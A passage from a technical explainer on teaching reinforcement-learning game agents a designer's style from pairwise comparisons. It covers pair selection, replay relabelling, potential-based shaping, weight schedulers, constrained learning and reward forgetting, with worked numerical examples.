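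In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues also trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that thousands of old answers would not outweigh the new ones. A designer who gives 50 or even 500 answers can keep them all.

### In turn or at the same time

The pseudocode runs the steps in sequence, but in the 2017 experiments the agent trained, people judged clips, and the reward network learned at the same time, each using the latest output of the others. None had to wait for the others to finish, but the method depended on a steady supply of answers. The paid judges worked at uneven rates, so many answers could come from a narrow range of situations. The researchers list this as one possible reason that training on human answers often worked slightly worse on Atari than training on the same number of synthetic ones. They also attribute one simulated robot's irregular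 progress to a single judge who departed from the usual schedule.

Microsoft Research leaves open whether designers would rather watch the training continuously or give feedback in batches. Batches suit a designer better because judging is much faster than training. Judges in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so ten comparisons take less than a minute, while a training run in a game can take hours. A designer could answer a batch, leave the agent to train and come back later. Training and collecting feedback at the same time makes more sense with a group of paid judges and thousands of comparisons.

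### Which pairs to show

The simplest way to choose pairs is at random. The main alternative is to choose pairs on which the ensemble of reward networks disagrees. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and had three networks each predict which clip in each pair a person would prefer. They showed people the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance. If the networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.107. If they give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the variance is only 0.007, so the pair is unlikely to be shown.

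Another rule, entropy sampling, selects pairs whose predicted probability is close to 50%. It can conflict with the disagreement rule. If all three networks predict exactly 50%, the entropy is at its maximum but the disagreement is zero. The clips may be equally good, in which case asking about them teaches the networks little. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, also includes versions that first collect uncertain pairs and then choose a varied subset, so that the person doesn't have to judge many nearly identical pairs.

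Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks it gave worse results than random choice. Its results in later tests were better, but the gains varied. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy both beat random choice when a four-legged robot learned to walk, but neither helped on two simpler robots. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement beat random choice on a running robot whether the process started with 25, 50 or 100 comparisons. The gap was widest at 50, with scores of 41.6 and 34.2. The researchers' explanation is that 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without special selection. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement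 in all its experiments because it "reliably resulted in highest performing policies" among the rules considered. In 2026, Adikari and colleagues found that entropy sampling consistently beat random choice, but the margin was small and clip length made a bigger difference. They kept random choice as their default.

Tests with synthetic labels may also overstate what a designer would gain. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves that choosing pairs by disagreement tends to select clips with similar total rewards, which often look alike. Suppose each network's estimate of a clip's total scatters around the true value by the same amount. If two clips are equally good, about half of the networks will favour each, which is the greatest possible disagreement. If one clip is clearly better, almost all the networks will favour it, so the pair will rarely be chosen. A program with a known reward function can rank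 two clips that differ by a hundredth of a point, but a person would have to guess.

Hu and colleagues offer another reason why such rules often achieve little. They trained an agent to cross a ten-by-ten square to a goal as directly as possible, and recorded which clips the usual rules selected from its stored experience. Random choice and disagreement both often selected clips of places the current policy no longer visited. Answers about those clips may improve the reward network overall, but they do little for the agent at that stage of training. The researchers therefore drew random pairs from only the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten. On six locomotion and three robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels, their full method, which also trained more on recent experience and cut up clips as described above, clearly outperformed PEBBLE, which used disagreement. When they took 20%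 or 50% of the pairs from the whole store instead, performance on the locomotion tasks fell.

A pair can also compare new behaviour with old. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) takes one clip from the newest trajectory and the other from a store of earlier ones. It measures disagreement on a scale from 0, when all networks in the ensemble favour the same clip, to 1, when they split evenly. The person sees a pair only if its score exceeds a set threshold. When teaching a style, the designer can also use these pairs to see whether the last round of training moved the agent closer to the intended style.

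These results favour starting with random pairs of recent clips if the designer can give about 50 comparisons. Choosing pairs by disagreement becomes worth trying after a few dozen answers, provided the designer can skip pairs that look the same.

### What changes when the agent is already competent

An untrained agent moves at random, so its first clips are hard to judge and cover few situations. To get around this, Lee and colleagues let the agent explore before anybody judged it. During this phase they ignored the task and rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar states:

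$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the agent has already visited, so the reward is high in states far from any it has visited. After 10,000 steps of exploring with this reward, the agent produced more varied and coherent behaviour. The four-legged robot then learned faster and reached a higher final level of performance than without the exploration phase.

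A base agent behaves sensibly without this help. Both clips usually show it doing its job, so the designer can focus on how it behaves while doing it. But training on the task reward tends to remove variation. Once an agent has found the fastest route, trying others earns it no extra reward, and the designer can't pick a central route if no clip shows one.

A small calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose the base agent takes a visibly wider path in one run out of 200. A designer who judges 50 pairs, with each clip from a different run, sees 100 runs. The chance that at least one of them shows the wider path is

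$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

If the agent takes that path once in 10,000 runs, the chance is 1%. But the designer doesn't need to see the finished style. If some clips show the agent a little further from the wall than others, the designer can prefer those, the policy will shift, and the next round will include clips where the agent is further out again. The loop can reach a style that the base agent never showed, as long as each round contains some variation in the right direction.

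Some policies are deterministic, meaning that they always choose the same action in the same state. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) used such a policy to drive a mobile robot to a goal past a person and several obstacles, so two runs from the same starting point gave identical clips. The usual remedy, which served as the paper's baseline, is to vary the start, the goal, the person's position and the obstacles. The clips then differ, but the designer is comparing behaviour in different situations, and one clip may look better just because its path was clear.

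De Heuvel and colleagues instead made four copies of the trained policy and trained them to act differently from one another. The method adds a term to the loss of each copy $i$:

$$L_i = -\kappa \left( \frac{d}{8} + \frac{1}{4} \right) \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i - a_j)^2$$

Here, $a_i$ is the speed and turning command that copy $i$ would give in a given state, $a_j$ is another copy's command, $d$ is the distance to the goal in metres, and κ sets the strength. The copies lower their loss by giving different commands. The factor in brackets is 1 at six metres from the goal and 0.3 at 0.4 metres, where the robot counts as having arrived, so the copies can take different routes but still come together at the end. The designer sees two complete drives that have the same start, goal and obstacles and differ only in behaviour.

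Variety reduced how often the agent reached the goal, from 94% of runs for the original policy to an average of 91% for the four copies. The copies' success rate fell quickly once κ exceeded about 0.07. Some copies also started to drive in loops, so the researchers added a separate penalty to discourage this. They also filtered out looping and colliding drives before choosing pairs.

They then fine-tuned the original policy on comparisons made by a program that always chose the drive that stayed further from the person. The table compares their method with the baseline, which used four-second clips of one policy in varied scenes. The figures are averages over ten repetitions with 100 drives each.

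| Agent | Closest distance to the person (m) | Reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 1.2 | 94.0 |
| Four varied policies, 15 comparisons | 3.2 | 89.8 |
| Four varied policies, 60 comparisons | 2.1 | 92.4 |
| One policy in varied scenes, 15 comparisons | 2.5 | 93.9 |
| One policy in varied scenes, 60 comparisons | 2.7 | 86.8 |

With 15 comparisons, the four policies taught the robot to keep a much greater distance. With 60, they did worse than the baseline and worse than they had with 15. The baseline's clips were shorter and also came from different scenes, so the gain at 15 comparisons may not come from the variety alone. Matching the scenes should also make comparisons less confusing for people, but the experiment couldn't test this because a program made the comparisons. The researchers had not yet run a user study.

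Adding randomness when recording the clips can provide variety without extra training. The pendulum tutorial takes 5% of its recorded steps from deliberately exploratory behaviour. For a base agent, a little noise in the actions would produce slightly different paths. Too much noise would make the agent clumsy, and the designer would end up choosing the less clumsy clip instead of the more stylish one.

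Old versions of the policy are another source of clips. A method that stores experience already has clips from every stage of training, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* takes one clip in each pair from such a store. Engineers could also save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy's weights at different points in training, and record clips from several of them. Early checkpoints are less competent, so the most useful ones are probably those saved after the agent had learned to reach its goal but before it had settled on a single route.

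### Training the policy while its reward changes

In this loop, the reward function changes after every batch of answers, whereas it stays fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning. The two main families of learning algorithm handle these changes differently.

A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, scores the new trajectories with the current reward, and makes the actions that led to high returns more likely. It then discards the trajectories and collects new ones, so outdated rewards never build up. Christiano and colleagues chose such methods for this reason, using A2C for Atari and TRPO for robots. They had to make one adjustment to TRPO, which limits how much the policy can change in each update and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. That may not be enough when the reward is changing, so they added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice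 of actions random. In fine-tuning, such a bonus would also help preserve variety in the clips.

The drawback is that these methods throw away a lot of experience. An off-policy method instead keeps past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly. PEBBLE brought this approach to preference learning in 2021, using the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. Each entry in the buffer contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The reward network computes the reward when the step is recorded, so the stored rewards are out of date once the network is next updated.

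Outdated rewards do harm because of how an off-policy method learns. It trains a second network to estimate the value $Q(s,a)$, the return that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Leaving out SAC's extra term for randomness, each update moves the estimate towards

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy would choose there. The policy then learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

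Suppose the early reward network gives 0.5 to each step along a wall, and γ is 0.9. An agent that keeps following the wall can expect a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After more comparisons, the network gives these steps −0.5, so the correct value is −5. If the buffer still holds only the old rewards, each update moves the estimate towards 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, and the error persists. If half of the stored steps have the old reward and half the new one, the estimate settles at 0, and the agent learns to treat following the wall as neutral.

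Lee and colleagues solved this by relabelling. Whenever the reward network changes, their method uses it to recompute every reward in the buffer. Relabelling made a large difference in their test on the four-legged robot with 1,400 synthetic comparisons. Adikari and colleagues use the same technique. With a style reward, only the style part needs replacing, since the task reward of a stored step remains correct.

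Relabelling immediately corrects the rewards, but not the value estimates the agent has already learned from the old ones. In the example, the first update after relabelling takes the estimate from 5 to −0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 4, and the next takes it to 3.1. The estimate falls below zero only after seven full updates. With γ at 0.99, which Christiano and colleagues used for Atari, it would take 69. Until then, the policy still treats wall-following as worthwhile. Fine-tuning starts with the same problem, because the base agent's value estimates come from the task reward alone. Policy-gradient methods that use value estimates are also affected, though they depend on them less.

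Hu and colleagues addressed this delay by training more on recent experience. They drew half of each training batch from the whole buffer and half from the latest trajectories, which also supplied the clips. The value estimates then improve fastest around the current behaviour, where the reward network is most accurate. Their results depended on combining this sampling method with their choice of recent clips.

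Despite these complications, reusing experience helps when experience is scarce. When Adikari and colleagues replaced their off-policy algorithm with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, the agent learned far less in the same number of environment steps. PPO was just as slow with the true reward, so the difference came from the algorithm, not the comparisons. Reuse therefore matters for slow games, such as the one an engineer described to Jacob and colleagues.

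De Heuvel and colleagues fine-tuned their robot without collecting any new experience. They relabelled the base agent's buffer with a combination of style and task reward and trained on it in blocks of 10,000 updates, testing the policy after each block and keeping the best version. A studio could try a style this way and run the game only for testing, but the buffer has to contain the wanted behaviour or something close to it.

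### Why the comparisons have to continue

Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all the comparisons at the start and trained the reward network only once, although this would be a simpler procedure. They tested it with synthetic labels and about as many comparisons as in their normal procedure. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

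The researchers explain that the reward network had learned only part of the true reward, because the agent's later behaviour differed from the behaviour in the judged clips. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many points lost and very few won. By the time the agent could return every ball, it was in situations that nobody had judged. In the normal procedure, the endless rallies would have appeared in new clips, and any clip with a winning shot would have been preferred to them.

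Hu and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem. On some of the harder robot tasks, their agents at first learned faster than an agent trained on the true reward, but stopped improving after the comparisons ended. When the program continued answering comparisons throughout training, the agents often stayed ahead.

Two results show that the reward network does not always need new clips when the agent's behaviour changes. De Heuvel and colleagues collected all their comparisons before fine-tuning, and their robot still learned to keep its distance. Adikari and colleagues asked questions throughout training but took every clip from the initial exploration phase, and on the running robot their agent earned over 90% of the return of an agent trained with the true rewards. In both cases the clips were more varied than those of an untrained Pong player, so the reward network had probably seen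 something similar to what the agent did later. Timing therefore seems to matter less than whether the judged clips cover the agent's eventual behaviour.

When teaching a style, nobody can be sure in advance that the clips cover the places the agent will reach. The base agent's clips show its current routes, which training is meant to change. If the designer prefers paths further from the wall, the policy will move outwards until it reaches places that no clip has shown, where the network's scores are guesses. A few comparisons at that point train the network on how far is too far. Collecting comparisons in batches throughout training lets the designer make them before the agent has settled into the new behaviour.

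## How is the style reward combined with the task reward?

A learning algorithm can maximise only one number, so somebody has to decide how to combine the task reward with the style reward. The usual choice is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + w \, r_{\text{style}}$$

Microsoft Research gives each reward its own weight and adds the results. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only their ratio matters. Here $w$ is the style weight divided by the task weight. At $w = 0.5$, the agent will trade up to half a point of task reward for one extra point of style.

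### Choosing the weight

Suppose a navigation task gives 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 point per step. The agent can follow the wall closely (route A), take a central path (route B), or wander in the open until the run ends at the 100-step limit (route C). The reward network gives higher scores to states far from the walls, so C has the highest style score per step. The last three columns show the total reward at three weights, without discounting.

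| Route | Steps | Task reward | Style per step | Total style | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, along the wall | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| B, central | 12 | 8 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| C, never finishes | 100 | −100 | 1.0 | 100.0 | −80.0 | −50.0 | 50.0 |

The designer wants B. It beats A when 8 + 9.6w exceeds 10 + 2w, so the weight w must be above 0.26. It beats C when 8 + 9.6w exceeds −100 + 100w, so w must also be below 1.19. If the weight is too low, the agent scrapes along the wall as before, and if it is too high, the agent stays in the open to collect style reward and never reaches the goal.

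Microsoft Research saw the second failure in practice. Its agent moved to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal.

The range of weights that work also shifts when the reward network changes, so a weight that works in one round may fail in the next. If all the style scores were twice as large, the range would run from 0.13 to 0.60. The zero point of the scores matters even more, and comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine it. If every score were lower by 1, waiting in the open would earn nothing, and B would win for any weight between 0.36 and 45. An engineer could therefore subtract the highest score from every score, so that the agent never earns a positive style reward for lingering. But in a game where the agent can end a run early by dying, negative scores would give it a reason to do so.

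### Potential-based shaping

Microsoft Research used potential-based shaping, which other researchers had developed to speed up learning, to stop the style from overwhelming the task. An agent that earns a reward only at a distant goal learns slowly, so engineers often add rewards for progress along the way, but these can backfire. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent riding a bicycle earned a reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

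Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward. Their remedy starts with a potential φ, a function that gives each state a score, such as its closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a much higher potential and loses reward when it moves back, so riding in a circle brings no lasting gain.

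The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over a run. For three steps, the discounted sum is

$$[\gamma\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\phi(s_2) - \gamma\phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\phi(s_3) - \phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle of the run appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its potential cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states the result for a run of any length $N$, where $G$ is the return without shaping and $G'$ the return with it:

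$$G' = G + \gamma^N \phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so $\phi(s_0)$ lowers every policy's return by the same amount. If the other term is zero, this is the only change shaping makes to the return, so the policy that was best before is still best. This holds for any potential, even a misleading one, and in any environment.

If runs never end, the other term vanishes as long as the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, because $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero. If runs do end, the final state must have a potential of zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what happens otherwise. In its example, an agent can step from its starting state, which has a potential of 0, to one of two goals. The first goal gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With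 shaping, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the first goal and 1,000γ for the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. The final state is wherever the run stops, even if a time limit cuts it off. The same state keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it.

The potential must also depend on the state alone. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), if it depends on the action too, it shifts the value of each action by a different amount. The agent must then correct for these shifts when choosing an action, or its best policy may change.

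*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proved a converse. According to its abstract, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. This makes potential-based shaping the safe choice for its original purpose but raises a difficulty for style, because a designer wants the agent's final behaviour to change.

### Why did the agent show the style?

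Microsoft Research says its software subtracts the previous step's style reward from the current step's total reward, so the style score serves as the potential in potential-based reward shaping. The researchers report that, with this change, the agent was better at both keeping the task reward high and displaying the style.

The proof explains the first improvement but not the second. With a final potential of zero and no discount, the shaped returns of routes A, B and C are 10, 8 and −100, each minus the same starting potential. Wandering in the open is no longer worthwhile at any weight, but A's return is now two points higher than B's at every weight, so the agent should have gone back to the wall.

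The researchers' statements leave this open. The blog post says that the best policy for the original task remains the same. Aytemiz and colleagues write that shaping "doesn't change resulting agent behavior" but makes that behaviour much easier to reach. If the unchanged behaviour is the wall-hugging path, the designer has gained nothing. If it is the central path, either their formula differed from the theorem's or the agent had not yet reached its best policy. Shaping could also affect which policy an agent settles on when several are equally good, but in later runs the agents gave up as much as 40 points of task reward, so their routes were not equally good. Neither publication gives the exact formula, so any explanation is an inference.

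**A missing discount factor.** The description in the blog post doesn't mention γ. If the software subtracted the plain style scores while the agent maximised a discounted return, the terms would not cancel completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t [\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)] = \gamma^{N-1}\phi(s_N) - \phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} \gamma^{t-1}\phi(s_t)$$

The last term is an ordinary style reward multiplied by 1 − γ. An agent that enters a state with a score of 1 gains one point immediately and loses one point a step later. At γ = 0.99, the later loss is discounted to 0.99 points, so the agent gains a net 0.01 points for each step it spends in such a state.

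This small remainder can produce a lasting style if the weight is large enough. With a discount of 0.99 on all rewards, B wins under the plain weighted sum for weights between 0.30 and 1.29. With the undiscounted subtraction and a final score of zero, it wins for weights between 33 and 128. At a weight of 50, an agent trained on the plain sum would stay in the open, while one trained with the subtraction would take the central path. This matches the improvement that Microsoft Research reported. The plain sum would also have given much the same result with a weight about a hundred times smaller.

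If the software did not set the final score to zero, the term $\gamma^N\phi(s_N)$ would remain in the return. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps this term on purpose, giving up the guarantee to learn faster, because a final potential of zero makes all runs that miss a sparsely rewarded goal look equally bad. But the term doesn't explain the central path. Routes A and B end at the same goal, so their final scores differ only through the discount, which is 0.904 after ten steps and 0.886 after twelve. A positive score at the goal favours A, the shorter route, while a negative one favours B but would have to be below −120 after weighting, at γ = 0.99, to overcome A's advantage. A high score at the end of an unfinished run would draw the agent towards stopping in the open, which is the failure the researchers wanted to prevent.

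**A reward network that changes during training.** The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, while a reward network changes after every batch of answers. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this limitation, and Devlin later co-wrote the Microsoft proposal. If $\phi_k$ is the potential at step $k$, the extra reward is

$$F_k(s, s') = \gamma \phi_{k+1}(s') - \phi_k(s)$$

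The software has to use the same version of the potential when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves. If an update raises a state's score from 0.2 to 0.8 just after the agent gets there, the software should still subtract 0.2 on departure, because that is what the agent received. Subtracting the style reward recorded at the previous step does this automatically.

For an agent that learns from stored experience, Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recomputing old rewards. If the software calculates both terms of the difference with the current network, the agent faces a series of ordinary shaping problems, one for each version of the network, all with the same best policy. If it updates only the term for the arrival state and keeps the old value for the departure state, the sum no longer telescopes and the best policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. A changing network could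 therefore explain the style only if the software contained an error like this.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) improves its potential throughout training, relying on the guarantee that the best policy stays the same even when the potential changes. This guarantee is desirable there because the potential estimates how close a state is to the goal.

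The theorem concerns only the best policy, so an agent whose training stops early can still favour the style, even if the shaping is exact. After its first step, the base agent expects 11 more points of task reward if it follows the wall and 9 if it takes the central path. With a weight of 4, the potentials of these two states are 0.8 and 3.2. The agent's initial value estimates come from the task alone and leave out the points that the shaping will later subtract. In the first updates, the wall therefore appears to be worth 11.8 and the central path 12.2, so the agent starts to prefer the centre. As it learns about the later subtractions, its estimates for the two states fall to 10.2 and 5.8. Adding the potentials then gives 11 and 9, which puts the wall ahead again.

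Each batch of answers that raises the central path's scores would renew this temporary preference. An engineer could then keep an agent with the desired style by stopping training at the right moment, but further training would remove the style.

Practical details can also matter more than the theorem suggests. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes shaping as adding a potential and removing it at the next transition. Bahrpeyma reports the paper's finding that adding a constant to the potential measurably improved deep reinforcement learning, although it makes no difference in the idealised theory.

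The missing discount factor seems the most likely of these explanations. It fits the published description, changes the best policy permanently, and favours the central path. Early stopping fits less well, because in the runs with different minimums the task reward fell to each minimum, and Microsoft Research does not report a recovery. However, the researchers don't state whether those runs used shaping. Training for much longer with the discount factor included and the final score set to zero would test this directly. Under the theorem, the agent would eventually return to the wall.

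Most research on shaping aims to remove the influence of the added reward by the end of training. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one method turns any reward function into a potential, but later work showed that this conversion can still change the best policy. That work proposed an algorithm called PIES, which instead gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero. Applied to a style reward, PIES would fade out the style the designer asked for. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successes in robotics have used simpler added rewards, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A designer who wants a lasting style also needs a reward that changes which policy is best, and so needs another way to protect the task.

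### Setting a minimum instead of a weight

According to Microsoft Research, shaping made an acceptable weight easier to find, but the designer still had to choose one. A minimum task reward can be easier to interpret than a weight, because a ratio of four parts style to one part task has no obvious connection to what the agent does on screen. For example, if the only task reward is a penalty of one point per second, a total of −15 means that the agent took 15 seconds, so a designer can ask for as much style as possible within that time.

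Microsoft Research built an automatic scheduler to do this. The designer sets the minimum, and the scheduler adjusts the style weight as the agent's performance changes. The weight falls in a straight line from its maximum at the agent's starting performance to zero at the minimum. Written as a formula, the rule is

$$w = w_{\max} \cdot \frac{J - J_{\min}}{J_{\text{start}} - J_{\min}}$$

where $J$ is the agent's current task reward per run and $w$ always stays between 0 and $w_{\max}$. Suppose the agent starts at 150, the minimum is 110 and the maximum weight is 4. At a task reward of 130, the agent has used half of its allowance, and the weight is 4 × 20/40 = 2. At 120 the weight is 1. At 110 or below it is zero, so the agent trains on the task alone until its performance recovers.

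The researchers tested five minimums for the task reward, between 150 and 110, always starting with an agent that earned about 150. In each run, the task reward fell to the minimum. Lower minimums produced more of the style, measured as the mean distance from the nearest wall. With a minimum of 150, the agent did not move away from the walls, because it could not give up any task reward.

The minimum controlled the trade-off between task and style across the whole tested range, which is more useful than finding a single good weight. However, all the runs used one simple navigation task.

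The scheduler also has a maximum weight setting, which affects how much of the allowance the agent uses. Suppose an agent trained with a constant weight $w$ settles at a task reward of 150 − 20w. With a minimum task reward of 110 and a maximum weight of 4, the scheduler's rule becomes w = (J − 110)/10. Both formulas hold at a task reward of 123 and a weight of 1.33, so training would settle there and leave 13 points of the allowance unused. With a maximum weight of 40, training would settle at 112. The published runs ended at their minimums, which suggests the researchers chose a high maximum weight.

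A high maximum makes the weight more sensitive to noise in the measured task reward. In this example, a chance fluctuation of one point changes the weight by 0.1 if the maximum is 4 and by 1 if it is 40. The weight is also highest at the agent's starting performance, so the agent may abandon the goal early in fine-tuning and have to recover after the scheduler has cut the weight. A designer could easily mistake this for a failed run.

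### Constrained reinforcement learning

The scheduler is a simple version of an older idea. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one reward while keeping another above a limit. For style, the problem is

$$\text{maximise } J_{\text{style}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \ge J_{\min}$$

The standard method introduces a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the policy to maximise

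$$J_{\text{style}}(\pi) + \lambda \, [J_{\text{task}}(\pi) - J_{\min}]$$

The algorithm raises λ, making the task more important, while the agent's task reward is below the limit, and lowers λ while the reward is above it. Dividing the expression by λ gives a weighted sum with a style weight of 1/λ, so the method in effect searches for the style weight automatically.

Unlike the scheduler, the multiplier depends on past performance. The scheduler calculates the weight from current performance alone, which is why performance can settle above the minimum. The multiplier keeps changing as long as there is a gap between performance and the minimum, so it can't settle with part of the allowance unused if the agent could use that part to improve its style. But the multiplier can overshoot, because it takes time to come back down after a long shortfall.

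Routes A and B show why the multiplier may never settle. Suppose the designer sets a minimum task reward of 9, which neither route earns exactly. At style weights just below 0.26, the agent takes A and earns 10, which is above the minimum, so the algorithm raises the style weight. Just above 0.26, the agent switches to B and earns 8, which is below the minimum, so the algorithm lowers the weight. The switch would be less abrupt in an environment with many intermediate routes. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that such oscillation is an inherent drawback of the method and makes learning unstable, and that the results depend on the multiplier's starting value.

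*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained learning to robot style. Its method, ConsMimic, learns the style from recorded movements instead of comparisons. The recordings often fit the task badly. For example, a humanoid robot had to climb stairs while imitating movements recorded on flat ground, so copying them faithfully would make it fail.

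ConsMimic sets its limit as a share α of the best task performance the agent has achieved. It first trains the agent on the task alone, until performance levels off, and uses the result as the initial best value. If the agent later does better, the limit rises with it. Two separate networks estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected, one for the task and one for style. The software normalises these two estimates, called advantages, and combines them:

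$$A = \sigma(\lambda)\, A_{\text{task}} + [1 - \sigma(\lambda)]\, A_{\text{style}}$$

The function σ converts λ into a number between 0 and 1. Task and style count equally when λ is 0, and when λ is 2 the task has a weight of 0.88 and style 0.12. Keeping the weights between 0 and 1 makes training more stable. Because of the normalisation, doubling all the style scores no longer changes the balance between task and style, which it would do in a plain weighted sum.

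The researchers compared ConsMimic with training on the task alone and with fixed style weights of 0.2 and 0.5. They used six tasks for a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with five runs each. ConsMimic performed the tasks about as well as the agents trained on the task alone, and it imitated the recordings better than every other method that could do the tasks. A fixed weight of 0.5 gave the closest imitation but failed on stairs and stepping stones. The best fixed weight therefore depends on the terrain, which supports adjusting the weight automatically.

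They also varied α on the robot arm. Its task was to reach a target, and the recording showed a wavy path. At α = 1.0 the arm did not follow the recording. At 0.9 it picked up some of the waviness, and at 0.8 it followed the recording fully while still meeting the limit. Lowering the minimum in the Microsoft runs had a similar effect.

Walking at 2 metres per second, a real four-legged robot, an ANYmal-D, did 14.5% less mechanical work than when it was trained on the task alone (1,143 joules instead of 1,337). This saving is uncertain, because the reported spread was about 500 joules for each version. The change in the time its feet spent in the air is much clearer. It rose from 0.28 to 0.37 seconds per step, which the researchers describe as a more agile trot.

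The constraint doesn't depend on where the style reward comes from, so a reward network trained on comparisons could replace the imitation reward. However, the limit works only when task rewards are positive. If the best agent needs 10 seconds and scores −10, a share of 0.9 gives a limit of −9, which no agent can reach. A designer would have to specify an allowance in seconds instead. The limit also never falls, so a single lucky measurement could set it too high for the rest of training.

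Both the scheduler and constrained learning usually control an average, so an agent can meet the requirement even if it occasionally fails. If the minimum average task reward is 7, route B exceeds it by one point. The agent can then wander in the open in about one run out of 108 and take route B otherwise. This lowers its average task reward to exactly 7 and raises its average style reward from 9.6 to 10.4. That is an improvement under the stated objective, but a player would see a character that sometimes fails to reach the goal. To prevent this, the designer can also require a minimum share of runs to reach the goal. A penalty for departing from the base agent's policy would also discourage it.

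## How does the agent lose its competence or exploit the learned reward?

Requiring a minimum task reward protects the agent's competence only if the task reward is sound. In some projects the task reward is a learned network that new comparisons can damage, and in others there is no task reward at all. Even with a sound task reward, the agent may find behaviour that earns a high style score but no designer would choose. This exploitation is most likely when there are few comparisons and they cover few states.

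### What the agent or its reward can forget

In the 2021 design, a separate network learns the style, while the task reward remains a formula that an engineer wrote, so the designer's answers can't change it. The policy can still lose its competence, as it did when Microsoft's agent stayed still far from the walls, but the loss shows up in the task reward. Further training with a smaller style weight can then restore the skill.

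The second design has a single reward network, which learned the task from earlier comparisons. The engineer then updates this network with the style comparisons, which can overwrite what it learned about the task. If that happens, the reward no longer favours doing the task, so both the existing agent and a new one will fail at it however long they train on that reward.

A third arrangement has no task reward. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) starts with robot policies that learned by copying human demonstrations, then fine-tunes them on a learned preference reward alone. The policy's weights are the only record of how to do the task, so if fine-tuning erases that skill, the reward will not restore it.

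### When the reward network forgets the task

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) studied the single-network design in *FLoRA* and named its characteristic failure catastrophic reward forgetting. In their main example, a reward network had learned from 5,000 comparisons to score a simulated robot arm on closing a drawer. They then retrained the whole network on 200 more comparisons to teach a new style, closing the drawer from the right. The retrained network gave high scores only to a narrow range of situations. An agent that trains on such scores learns to avoid the left side, but it may push the table instead of the drawer.

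The cause is that 200 comparisons can change every weight in the network, while the old comparisons no longer hold any of them in place. FLoRA therefore freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It borrows this technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, from work on language models. If $W_0$ is the frozen weight matrix of a layer and $x$ is the layer's input, the new output is

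$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

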